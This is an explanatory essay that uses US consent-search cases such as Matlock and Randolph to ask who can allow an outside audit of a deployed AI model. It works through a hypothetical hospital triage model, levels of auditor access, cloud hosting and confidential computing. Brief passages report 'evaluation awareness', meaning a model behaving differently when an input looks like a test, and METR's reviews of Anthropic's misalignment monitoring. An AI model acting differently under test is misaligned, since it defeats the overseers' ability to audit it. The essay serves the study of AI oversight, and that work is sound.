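# Can a deployer consent to an outside audit of a model the developer controls? Matlock, Georgia v. Randolph and access to AI models

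## Who controls a deployed AI model, and what does an auditor need?

In an AI audit, an outside person or body examines an AI model or how an organisation uses one. Public authorities and researchers ask for audits because a model can treat people unequally or fail in ways its developer never noticed. More than one organisation usually controls a model in daily use. One company trained it, another may run it on its computers, and a third uses it with customers or patients. These companies can disagree about whether an outsider should examine the model.

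American courts have long dealt with a similar disagreement, in which police want to search a shared home and only one occupant consents. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that one occupant's consent could justify a search against another who was absent. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), it held that police could not rely on one occupant's consent against another who stood at the door and refused. Applying these cases to an AI model is argument by analogy, with no settled law behind it. How far the analogy reaches depends first on what the developer and the deployer each control.

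### A hospital and its suppliers

A hypothetical hospital receives several thousand referral letters a week. Staff used to read each one and decide how soon the patient should see a specialist. Now a language model reads the letters first and marks them urgent or routine. A few doctors have noticed that patients from one ethnic group seem to wait longer, and the hospital wants an outsider to test whether the model treats patients unequally.

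The developer is the company that trained the model and claims the rights in it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work. It has no machines that could run the model, so it rents access through a cloud company, the host, which stores and runs it. The auditor is a private firm with experience of medical software. The hospital is willing to give the auditor access, but nobody has yet asked the host. The developer has refused because it fears for its trade secrets and doubts that the auditor will interpret the results fairly.

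Physically, these companies share a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and the developer's training process sets their values. When a letter arrives, the host's computers turn the text into numbers, pass them through the weights layer by layer and produce a reply one fragment of a word at a time, without changing the weights. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can therefore run the model for as long as they like, but a hospital that sends letters and reads replies never handles the files.

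### What each level of access lets an auditor find

The easiest evidence to get is in the hospital's own records: the letters it sent to the model, the marks the model returned, the hospital's written instructions to the model, and what later happened to each patient. Neither the developer nor the host has the patient outcomes. With them, an auditor can count the patients whom the model marked routine and who went to the emergency department within a month, then compare the counts across groups. This measures harm to real people, which no laboratory test does, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused any difference. If the model marked 30% of one group's letters urgent and 24% of another's, the groups may differ in how ill they are or in how much detail their family doctors put in the letters.

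An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. This is enough to hold the illness constant while varying the patient's background. Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 letters, each in two versions that match in every clinical detail and differ only in the patient's name and background. In 920 pairs, both versions get the same mark. In the other 80 the marks differ, and in 60 of those the urgent mark goes to the same group. If background had no effect on the marks, the 80 pairs would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of √(80 × ½ × ½), or roughly 4.5. Sixty is about four and a half standard deviations above the expected 40, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide far less than once in ten thousand tries. This calculation is called McNemar's test. It remains valid when the model's replies vary randomly, because ordinary random variation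 doesn't favour either group.

A test like this will miss some things. It covers only the letters that the auditor thought to write. It tests the model and the hospital's instructions together, so the auditor has to vary the instructions to learn which of the two causes the gap. If the developer releases a new version next month, the result may describe a model that is no longer in use. A model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of the Claude models assessed the dangers of its own systems, lists as a limitation the possibility that such "evaluation awareness" is more common than the company believes.

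Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Some developers sell it as a service in which the customer uploads examples and receives a private, altered version of the model without seeing the weights. The auditor could fine-tune the model on a few hundred correctly marked letters and run the pairs again. If the gap closes, including on kinds of letters that were not in the training, the hospital has a way to fix the problem as well as evidence of it. Auditors also use fine-tuning to bring out abilities or habits that a developer's safety training has hidden and that ordinary questions do not reveal. These tests provide evidence about what the model can become after a little more training, but only indirect evidence about the version that reads the hospital's letters.

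White-box access means inspecting the weights and the internal computations. It lets an auditor test whether the model infers a patient's ethnicity from a postcode or the name of a clinic in letters that never mention ethnicity. The auditor records the internal values as the model processes each letter and trains a small classifier to predict ethnicity from them. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor suppresses that signal inside the model and runs the letters again. If the model then marks different letters as urgent, the signal had been influencing its output. This second step is needed because a model's internal values carry plenty of information that has no effect on its output. The auditor can also calculate which small change to a letter would most affect whether it is marked urgent, while a black-box tester has to guess. These methods are still new, and failing to find a signal is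 only weak evidence that there isn't one.

A copy of the weights gives an auditor independence from the developer, though it adds no new kind of measurement. The auditor can run a million letters without the developer seeing the questions, and can test exactly the same model a year later. A copy is also the hardest kind of access to ask for, because anyone who steals the file has the product. A developer that offers white-box inspection on its own machines avoids most of that risk, but can see whatever the auditor does.

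Records and paired letters would probably answer most of the hospital's question, and white-box work would help explain any gap the auditor found. Other questions require more access than any deployer has.

### What the developer keeps to itself

The developer's documents and internal systems contain much of what outsiders want to know about a model, such as how it was trained, which failures the developer has seen, and how well the developer watches for new ones. The best evidence of how much this material matters comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

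For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group study the risks of AI agents used inside the companies. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The developers gave METR non-public information and access to internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. Access to raw chains of thought falls somewhere between black-box and white-box access. They are outputs, but developers commonly show customers only a summary, so a hospital could not pass the raw text on to its auditor.

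A review from October 2026 shows that access to private material can change an assessment. Anthropic had published its August risk report with some passages removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could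 not have discovered this by sending test queries to a Claude model, however many they sent.

The terms of that review matter as much as its findings. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the text but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft. The three started before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) described that as employee-level access to internal systems.

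Wider access brought a different problem, limits on what METR could publish. In November METR published two more assessments. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its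 findings relied on that evidence.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the study, reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

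An evaluator who depends on the developer's invitation has reason to avoid offending the developer. This is a large part of the appeal of gaining access through the deployer, which has its own interest in what the audit finds. A deployer such as a hospital can give an auditor access to its records and its account, but not to the monitoring logs of Anthropic or any other developer, because it has never had them.

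### Four ways to deploy a model

How much the hospital can open depends on where the model runs. There are four common arrangements.

In the first, the developer runs its own service and the hospital sends letters to it over the internet. The developer holds the weights, sees the traffic subject to its privacy promises, and can close the hospital's account. It may rent its machines from a cloud company, but the hospital deals only with the developer.

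In the second, the developer delivers the model to a cloud host, and the host offers it to customers alongside other developers' models. The hospital has its account with the host, and the host bills the hospital.

A third possibility is for the customer to run the model on its own systems. A large hospital group might run it in its own data centre, and a defence or intelligence agency might run it on a network with no connection to the internet. The developer then has almost no view of the model. On an isolated network, it cannot monitor use, and it can update the model only if someone carries the new files in.

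Finally, some developers release the weights for anyone to download. The hospital and the auditor can then each run their own copy, and the auditor may need the hospital only for its records and its instructions to the model.

The table sets out what each party can do in practice. A licence or contract may forbid some of it.

| Arrangement | Query the model | Read the weights | Copy the weights | Change the model | Switch it off |
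|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer; deployer through its account | Developer | Developer | Developer; deployer by fine-tuning, if offered | Developer |
| Model on a cloud host | Deployer through its account; host | Host, unless hardware locks it out; developer has only its own original | Host, with the same exception; developer from its original | Developer supplies new versions and host installs them; deployer by fine-tuning, if offered | Host |
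| Deployer's premises or isolated network | Deployer | Deployer, unless the developer has sealed the files | Deployer, with the same exception | Deployer, if it can read the files; developer by delivering an update | Deployer; developer only through something built in, such as an expiring licence key |
| Openly released weights | Anyone running a copy | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Each holder, for their own copy only |

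In every row, the deployer can stop using the model, though this doesn't mean it can switch the model off for others. In every row, it can also send the model questions, so it could technically let an auditor do the same. The arrangements differ in who can read the weights. The hospital in the example uses a cloud host, so a company that is neither the developer nor the deployer holds the files.

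### How Amazon Bedrock divides control

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each geographic region where the service runs. AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, AWS puts a deep copy of the developer's software for running and training the model into the account. The developer has no access to the account, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's replies.

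If the hospital used Bedrock, the developer would not see the auditor's thousand pairs of letters and might learn of the audit from news coverage.

AWS's own staff also face limits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model of data security, under which the people who run Bedrock do not see customers' data. That rule has exceptions, which have changed during 2026. An older AWS help article, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, still says that Bedrock stores no inputs or outputs and that no human has access to them, but this is out of date for several leading models.

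The widest exception covers Anthropic's newest models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps every prompt and reply for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have people review them. The material stays within AWS, and Anthropic does not receive it. AWS's description of its abuse detection, however, names only Fable 5 and 5.1 and limits human review to traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged. A customer must accept the arrangement in advance by choosing the "aws_review" setting. If the hospital had set its account to keep nothing, Bedrock would block its requests to these models.

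For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, for automated checks. Four OpenAI models are exempt, including gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has released openly. Many other models are not subject to the retention rules at all. With Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, AWS retains nothing, whatever setting the customer picks. With any model, however, if Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may store and review the image and report it to the authorities.

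Customers that qualify for a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get zero retention even for the Fable models until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days like everyone else's, though the plan is to let them hold the encryption keys and supply the storage.

The rule was originally stricter. Anthropic dates its retention policy to 9 June 2026 and applies it to organisations that had zero retention, including those that reach its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bedrock customers could at first use Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, for 30 days' retention and human review. AWS now treats this as a legacy setting. Customers who chose it can leave it on, but AWS shares nothing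 with developers today.

The developer cannot access the account, but it still decides part of what happens inside, because AWS carries out the human review that the developer requires as a condition of access to the model. Developers can exercise control through their contract with the host as well as through physical possession, so a hospital that looked only at who owns the machines would underestimate the developer's control. The hospital should also keep its own logs from the first day. A customer can configure some requests so that Bedrock stores the reply for later retrieval, but the customer cannot retrieve data that AWS keeps only for safety review. An auditor who arrives in March to study January's letters will not find them at AWS, because the 30 days have passed, and could not have retrieved the safety copy through the hospital's account even before then.

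### How hardware can shut the host out

Confidential computing can prevent a host from giving an auditor access to the weights, even if the host owns the accounts. It uses hardware that keeps data and code unreadable, even to the host, while the machine is processing them. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and data sent over a network, but a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and an administrator with enough privileges could then read them from memory.

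With confidential computing, the processor sets aside an isolated region of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip. The chip then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software has loaded into the region. Whoever holds the key to the weights, such as the developer, compares the attestation with the software version it approved and releases the key only if they match. The weights are decrypted inside the region, the model runs there, and only its replies leave. If the host altered the software to copy the weights, the attestation would no longer match and the key holder would not release the key.

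The large cloud companies already sell this kind of protection to customers for their data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how Microsoft's customers can keep their own encryption keys and turn on confidential computing, which prevents Microsoft from reading their unencrypted data. AWS designed its system so that maintenance staff can use only a small set of commands, none of which can reach customer data, and no operator can bypass this restriction. Lu discusses customers' data rather than developers' weights, but the mechanism works the same way whatever the files contain. A developer could use it to protect its weights from a cloud host, or from a hospital that runs the model on its own servers.

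A host in that position can still cut the power, and the hospital can still send letters and read the marks. But neither has the key, so neither can show the auditor the weights, even if they want to. Permission from the machine's owner doesn't give the auditor access to the weights, just as a landlord's permission doesn't open a rented safe if the landlord doesn't know the combination.

### The Fourth Amendment in brief

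The shared-home cases interpret the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Officials conduct a search when they intrude on someone's person, home, papers or belongings to find something out, or when they otherwise invade privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A warrant is a judge's written authority for a search, and to obtain one police must show probable cause and specify the place and what they expect to find there. Courts presume that searching a home without a warrant is unreasonable. Under one exception, the consent search, police need no warrant if someone entitled to permit the search does so voluntarily. That person can be someone who shares the home, if they have what the courts call common authority over it. When police break these rules, the usual remedy is exclusion, under which prosecutors generally cannot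 use the evidence to prove their case at the trial of the person whose rights the police violated. Lu applies the same concepts to cloud computing, arguing that customers who encrypt their data and use confidential computing keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, so a government that forced a cloud company to open that data might be conducting an unconstitutional search.

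## When can one person who shares a place consent to a search?

The leading decision on shared homes, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Matlock* (1974), arose from a bank robbery in Wisconsin. On 12 November 1970, police arrested William Matlock in the front yard of the house in Pardeeville where he rented a bedroom. They knew he lived there but did not ask him which room was his or whether they could search it. While he sat in a squad car some distance away, three officers went to the door. Gayle Graff, whose parents leased the house, answered, and the officers told her they were looking for money and a gun. She let them in and said that she and Matlock shared the east bedroom upstairs. The officers found $4,995 in cash in a diaper bag in that bedroom's only closet.

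Graff later denied that she had consented. The trial judge found that she had consented voluntarily, but still refused to let prosecutors use the money against Matlock. The judge wanted proof that Graff shared the room. He would not count what she had told the officers because it was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that it is true. The other evidence included a double bed with two pillows, and men's and women's clothes in the closet and dresser. The judge thought the evidence supported at most a "mild inference" that the couple sometimes slept there together. The court of appeals agreed.

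The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice White wrote that consent from someone with common authority is "valid as against the absent, nonconsenting person with whom that ...". He added that the trial judge should have considered Graff's statements, which she was unlikely to have made up because living together unmarried was a crime in Wisconsin. The government had to show only that her authority was more likely than not, and the majority thought it had done so. But they sent the case back for the trial judge to weigh the evidence again and make the final finding.

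Justice Douglas dissented because the officers had faced no emergency and had plenty of time to get a warrant, so in his view Graff's authority over the bedroom did not matter. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, would have accepted her consent only if she knew she could refuse. The Supreme Court had rejected that requirement a year earlier in *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte*, which held that prosecutors must show that consent was voluntary in all the circumstances but need not prove that the person knew they could refuse.

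### The four conditions in footnote 7

A footnote to White's opinion defines common authority in four parts: mutual use of the property, joint access or control for most purposes, each sharer's own right to permit an inspection, and the others' assumption of the risk that one of them might do so.

Mutual use means that both people actually use the property. Graff, for example, slept in the east bedroom and kept her clothes there. Joint access or control is about how freely each person can get to it. White required only that people "generally" have this access or control for "most" purposes, so a couple who share a bedroom would presumably still have joint access to it if one kept a drawer private.

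Someone who permits a search in their own right does not rely on another person's permission, so prosecutors did not have to show that Matlock had ever told Graff she could let people in. Assumption of risk is the same idea from Matlock's side. By sharing the room, he accepted the chance that she would let outsiders in, whether or not he had thought about it.

Mutual use and joint access are facts that prosecutors can prove with evidence such as pillows and clothes. White presented the right to permit a search, and the assumed risk, as reasonable conclusions from those facts, so a prosecutor doesn't need separate evidence of what the absent person expected. Later courts have also reasoned in reverse. If someone has taken clear steps to keep the other sharer out, it is hard to argue that they accepted the risk, and judges have held for that reason that the other sharer lacked authority to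 consent.

Common authority does not require ownership. Graff neither owned the house nor held the lease, and Matlock paid for the bedroom. White wrote that common authority does not rest on property law and that a property interest alone does not create it. The rule covers "premises or effects", so it applies to a person's belongings as well as to buildings.

### The shared duffel bag

White's main precedent, *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), concerned the search of a duffel bag. As the Supreme Court described the case in *Matlock*, Frazier and his cousin both used the bag, which Frazier had left at the cousin's home. The cousin let police search it, and they found and took clothing that belonged to Frazier. Frazier objected that his cousin had permission to use only one compartment.

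The justices refused to consider which compartment of the bag the clothing came from, calling such distinctions "metaphysical subtleties". They held that Frazier had assumed the risk that his cousin would let someone look inside, because he had let the cousin use the bag and had left it in the cousin's house.

This ruling can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, a private understanding between two sharers never limits what either can show the police. On the narrow reading, the understanding in this case was too fine a distinction to matter, because the cousin had the whole bag at home and only his understanding with Frazier kept him out of the rest of it. The narrow reading fits better with later court decisions on locked containers and passwords.

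### People with keys but no authority

In footnote 7, White contrasted people who share a place with people who can merely get into it. His first example was a landlord. One Sunday in 1958, the owner of a house near Macon, Georgia, went to invite his new tenant to church. Nobody answered, and the place smelled of whiskey mash, so he called the police. Two officers found every window locked except one in the bathroom. The landlord told them to go in and helped lift one of them through the bathroom window. That officer found a large still and 1,300 gallons of mash in the living room.

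In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held the search unlawful and reversed the tenant's conviction. The government had argued that a landlord may enter to "view waste", that is, to check whether a tenant is damaging the property, and may bring police along. The majority replied that no Georgia case allowed a landlord to force his way in, and that the purpose of this entry was to find a still. Accepting the government's argument, they said, would leave tenants' homes safe only as long as their landlords wished. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that Chapman was "a tenant no more" because a Georgia statute provided that a tenant who made liquor could lose the lease. The majority answered that the landlord had not known about the liquor, or chosen to end the lease, before the officers climbed in. They also warned against deciding searches by the fine distinctions of property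 law, a warning White took up in *Matlock*.

In *Stoner v. California* (1964), police investigating an armed robbery traced a suspect to a hotel room in Pomona, California. He was out, but the night clerk agreed to let them in, and they found a pistol, along with glasses and a jacket like those witnesses had described. The Supreme Court held that the clerk's consent did not make the search lawful, because the right at stake belonged to the guest, and only the guest could give it up, personally or through an agent.

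Hotel staff do enter guests' rooms, often every day. The Supreme Court had addressed this in *United States v. Jeffers* (1951), where an assistant manager supplied the key and police found cocaine in a hotel room that belonged to the defendant's two aunts. Justice Clark wrote for the majority that a guest gives maids, janitors and repairmen permission to enter, but only "in the performance of their duties". *Jeffers* is weaker authority than *Stoner* on this point because the government had already conceded that the search violated the aunts' rights, and the argument was mostly about whether their nephew could challenge it. But in *Stoner* the Court cited *Jeffers* as a case in which it had refused to let a hotel's consent justify a search.

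Mutual use best explains why the hotel cases and *Frazier* treat limited permission differently. The limit matters for a maid, who has permission only to clean, but the justices dismissed it for the cousin, who supposedly had permission to use only one compartment of the bag. The cousin kept his own things in the bag, or at least used it for his own purposes, as Graff used the bedroom. A maid enters a guest's room to work for the guest or the hotel and has no use for the room herself. She may have access more often than some housemates do, but only for that job.

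### When the police are wrong about who lives there

Police at a door can't always tell whether the person who invites them in lives there. The Supreme Court left this problem open in *Matlock* and addressed it in *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990).

In July 1985, Gail Fischer met Chicago police at her mother's home, showing signs of a severe beating. She told them that Edward Rodriguez had attacked her that day and was now asleep in an apartment across town. She called it "our" apartment several times and said she had clothes and furniture there. She unlocked the apartment door with her key and let the officers in. They found cocaine in plain view and Rodriguez asleep in the bedroom.

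Fischer had in fact moved out almost four weeks earlier. She had taken her clothes and her children's, but left some furniture behind. She still stayed the night sometimes, but never went there when Rodriguez was out and never invited friends. Her name wasn't on the lease, and she paid no rent. At trial she said she had taken the key without his knowledge, although at an earlier hearing she had testified that he gave it to her. Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, thought it obvious that she lacked joint access or control for most purposes. The state had the burden of proving common authority and had not met it.

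That did not make the search unlawful, Scalia reasoned, because a reasonable mistake about the facts does not make a search unreasonable. Courts already accepted such mistakes elsewhere, for example when police had good grounds to arrest a suspect but mistook another man for him. A search can therefore be lawful when the person who consents has only apparent authority, meaning that the searcher reasonably but wrongly believes that person has common authority.

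The test is objective: a court asks whether the facts available to the officers at that moment would have led a reasonably cautious person to believe that the person consenting had authority. If not, the officers must find out more before going in, or risk that the person had no authority. Scalia warned that the circumstances may call for doubt even when someone expressly claims to live in a place. The police in Pardeeville had little reason to doubt Graff, who was wearing a robe and holding a child. Fischer was at her mother's home, and the record doesn't make clear whether she told the officers that she lived with Rodriguez or only that she used to. Asking whether she still lived there would have settled the matter. The justices left it to the Illinois courts to decide whether the officers' belief was reasonable even though they hadn't asked.

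Apparent authority does not justify the search in *Stoner*. The officers knew that they were dealing with a hotel clerk and that a guest had rented the room. They were not mistaken about the facts, so they could not reasonably have thought that the clerk had general control of the room.

Justice Marshall, dissenting with Justices Brennan and Stevens, disagreed with Scalia about why anyone can consent to a search of someone else's home. Marshall thought the other sharer's consent is effective only because a person who shares a place gives up some privacy in it. On that view, Rodriguez had given up no privacy to Fischer after she moved out, whatever the police believed. Scalia treated consent as one of several things that can make a search reasonable, so what the searcher knew mattered. Marshall would have made officers who rely on consent instead of a warrant bear the risk of being wrong.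 Scalia's view is the law, so the person whose home they search bears that risk if the mistake was reasonable.

### Passwords on a shared computer

A computer is a belonging, so it falls within "premises or effects". But unlike with a duffel bag, two people can use the same computer every day without being able to open each other's files. In an archived manual, the Department of Justice compares stored data to the contents of a closed container, which people generally expect to remain private. The Supreme Court has not decided how the *Matlock* test applies to a password, so the federal courts of appeals, each of which covers a region called a circuit, have decided this themselves.

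The most influential decision is the Fourth Circuit's *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001). Notra Trulock, a former head of intelligence at the Department of Energy, lived in Linda Conrad's townhouse. FBI agents questioned Conrad for about three hours. She told them that she and Trulock shared a computer but kept separate files, and that neither knew the other's password. She then signed a form consenting to a search. According to the complaint she and Trulock later filed, an agent then looked at Trulock's password-protected files.

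The judges had to assume that the complaint was true, because the case had not yet reached the evidence-gathering stage. On that assumption, Conrad's consent was involuntary, since her boss had told her that the FBI had a warrant and would break down her door. Even voluntary consent, they added, would have covered the computer in general but not Trulock's password-protected files. They relied on *United States v. Block* (1978), in which the same court had held that a mother could let police search her son's room but not the locked footlocker inside it. Although Conrad owned the house, Trulock had not assumed the risk that she would show his files to others, because he had hidden his password from her. The agents still escaped liability because no reported case had yet settled the question.

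Because the court had already found Conrad's consent invalid, it didn't need to rule on the passwords. But in *United States v. Buckner* (2007), the Fourth Circuit described its ruling on them as a holding and likened protected files to a "locked box" inside a shared area.

Without such a barrier, courts have generally upheld the consent. In *United States v. Stabile* (2011), the Third Circuit accepted it where the defendant had left his computers in a common part of the house with no password, much as it had a year earlier in *United States v. King*. The Eleventh Circuit went further in *United States v. Thomas* (2016), upholding a wife's consent even though her husband was the computer's main user and routinely deleted his browsing history. She had used the computer that morning, and they shared the password. The court gave particular weight to the fact that he had not set up a separate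 login or encrypted his files. It also rejected the argument that a computer holds too much private information for one user to consent to a full forensic search, noting that *Matlock* had involved the search of a home.

A password can lose its effect over time. In *United States v. Stanley* (2011), the defendant password-protected his files before he went to prison, and the computer's other user then had it to herself for two years. The Ninth Circuit held that the old password did not defeat her authority to consent.

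### Who has to find out about the password?

*Buckner* showed a disagreement about how much a password should count. Michelle Buckner let police take and search the family computer. According to Sidhu's *United States v. Buckner* (2007), her husband argued that he alone knew the password to the files he had created. The trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Buckner* (2006) accepted that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in those files, but allowed his wife to consent to a search of the whole drive because she had an "overarching interest in all aspects of the computer". That is hard to reconcile with *Trulock*, where Conrad also shared the computer. The Fourth Circuit instead upheld the search on apparent authority.

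The officers had copied the hard drive and examined the copy with forensic software. An ordinary login password controls what the computer shows to someone at the keyboard, but it usually leaves the files on the disk readable, so software can read them from a copy without going through the login screen. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, the software in *Buckner* searched every file automatically, including the protected ones, and the officers saw no sign that any had passwords. The judges indicated that the search might have been unlawful if the officers had deliberately avoided learning about the passwords by choosing software that wouldn't alert them.

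Unlike a login password, encryption makes even a copy of the disk unreadable without the key. The other user can't open the files, and the police can't read them by accident. Officers who find unreadable data on a drive would also have trouble claiming they didn't know someone had locked it.

FindLaw's *Consent Searches and the Fourth Amendment*, a commentary on *Buckner*, calls the result defensible under existing precedent. It adds that it is still debatable whether police should have believed Michelle Buckner had authority over all the files, since she had told them she used the computer only for games.

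Judges on the Tenth Circuit divided over the same problem three months later, in *United States v. Andrus*. Ray Andrus's father, who owned the house, consented to a search of a computer in it. As Schneier reports in *Third Party Consent and Computer Searches*, the majority compared a password-protected computer to a locked suitcase but upheld the search 2–1 because the officers reasonably believed the father had authority. Judge McKay thought officers should ask whether there is a password, and whether the person consenting knows it, before using software that bypasses passwords. When Andrus asked for a rehearing, the Tenth Circuit (2007) majority refused, over McKay's vote, and limited the ruling to its facts. These included the father's access to the computer, his payments for the internet connection, and an email address of his that someone had used to register with a website of interest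 to the police.

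## When does another occupant's refusal stop the search?

William Matlock was in a squad car when Gayle Graff let the police in, and they did not ask for his consent. In the Supreme Court case *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), an officer asked both occupants of a house for consent to search, and one agreed while the other refused.

Janet Randolph left her husband, Scott, in late May 2001 and took their son from Americus, Georgia, to her parents' home in Canada. She returned in July, but the record doesn't show whether she wanted to reconcile or to collect her things. On the morning of 6 July she complained to the police that Scott had taken the boy away after a dispute, and when officers arrived she told them that he used cocaine. Scott came back soon afterwards and said he had left the child with a neighbour because he feared she would take him out of the country. He also said that she, not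 he, abused drugs and alcohol.

One of the officers, Sergeant Murray, went with Janet to fetch the boy. Back at the house, she told him there was drug evidence inside. Murray asked Scott for permission to search, and Scott refused outright. Murray then asked Janet, who readily agreed and led him upstairs to a bedroom she described as Scott's, where he noticed a piece of drinking straw with powder on it. He went to his car for an evidence bag and called the district attorney's office, which told him to stop and apply for a warrant. When he returned, Janet withdrew her consent. The police took the straw, then got a warrant and found more evidence. Prosecutors charged Scott with possessing cocaine.

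The trial judge allowed the evidence because Janet had common authority over the house. Two Georgia appeal courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with them by five votes to three, with Justice Alito taking no part. The result was hard to predict because all four federal appeals courts that had considered the question, and most of the state courts, had ruled that one occupant's consent remains valid even if another objects.

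Justice Souter's majority opinion is narrow. Without a warrant, police may not rely on one resident's consent to search a shared dwelling for evidence if another resident is physically present and expressly refuses. The rule does not protect a resident who is at home but says nothing. The opinion held the search unreasonable "as to him", meaning the resident who refused, so Scott could keep the evidence out of his own trial. Souter declined to decide whether a third housemate who had not objected could do the same.

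### The caller at the door

Souter started from what people ordinarily expect of those they live with, which he thought explained why Graff's consent had been enough. A woman who answers the door with a baby on her hip plainly lives there, and visitors assume that anyone who lives in a place may ask them in. Her housemates know this too, so each accepts that another may let in someone he can't stand while he is out. A household might require everyone's approval for guests, but Souter thought such arrangements too rare for visitors to have to ask about them. Visitors don't assume that a landlord or a hotel manager may ask them in. A child of eight might be able to let a caller into the hall, but nobody would think the child could let a stranger search the parents' bedroom.

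Then Souter imagined one occupant inviting a caller in while another stands there saying "stay out". He wrote that no sensible person would enter without some very good reason. He found support in *Minnesota v. Olson* (1990), which protected the privacy of overnight guests partly because a host is unlikely to admit a visitor over a guest's objection. He reasoned that someone who lives in the house should be able to expect at least as much.

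This shows that a caller would hesitate, but not why the refusal should override the invitation. Souter argued next that people who share a home have no ranking among themselves, so none can overrule another about visitors. Property law lets each co-owner use the whole place, limited only by the others' equal right. If they can't get along, a court will divide the property and end the arrangement rather than decide who is being unreasonable about guests. He made an exception for recognised hierarchies, such as a parent and child, or soldiers of different ranks in a barracks.

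If neither occupant can overrule the other, a disputed invitation gives the police no better claim to enter than no invitation at all. They are outside a home without a warrant, so the law's long-standing protection of the home decides the matter. The argument depends on that protection because the occupants' equality can't settle the dispute by itself. As Chief Justice Roberts pointed out in dissent, Scott had no more authority to insist on keeping a guest out than Janet had to insist on letting one in. Souter broke the tie by relying on the privacy of the home.

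Souter also had to explain footnote 7 of *Matlock*, where White wrote that each sharer can permit an inspection "in his own right". If the right is Janet's own, it's odd that Scott can cancel it by objecting. Souter replied that White meant the authority that custom gives to people who live together, not an enforceable property right, and that White had applied it only against someone who was absent.

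### Other ways to get the evidence

Souter distinguished a search for evidence from an entry to protect someone. If police have good reason to believe that an occupant faces violence, they may enter over another occupant's objection, for example so that a frightened person can pack and leave safely. Once lawfully inside, they may seize evidence in plain view. An argument on the doorstep can also create an emergency, because the objector now knows what the police want and may be able to destroy it before they get a warrant. Police can sometimes prevent this by keeping the suspect out of the home while they apply for one, as the justices had allowed in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001).

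The occupant who wants to help can tell the police what she knows, and they can take her information to a judge. She may also be able to hand over the evidence herself. Souter cited *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), a murder case. While police questioned Mr Coolidge, two other officers visited his wife and asked whether he owned any guns. She offered to get them, apparently believing they would help clear him. The officers went with her to the bedroom, where she gave them four guns and the clothes she said he had worn on the night of the murder. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use all of it because the officers had not coerced her and had no duty to stop her or "avert their eyes".

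Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought *Coolidge* should have decided Scott Randolph's case as well. He wrote that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and that no search had taken place because neither wife had acted as an agent of the police. Janet Randolph had led the sergeant to the straw of her own accord, much as Mrs Coolidge had led officers to the guns. In both cases officers walked into a bedroom at a wife's invitation, but Mrs Coolidge collected the objects and handed them over, while Sergeant Murray asked to search, went in and saw the straw. Thomas called that distinction unduly formalistic. After *Randolph*, however, an occupant can generally hand objects to the police despite the other's wishes, but can't authorise a police search if the other refuses at the door.

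Souter admitted that these alternatives would sometimes fail, because the helpful occupant may know too little to show probable cause and there may be no emergency. He accepted that some evidence would then stay in the house.

### Breyer's narrower vote

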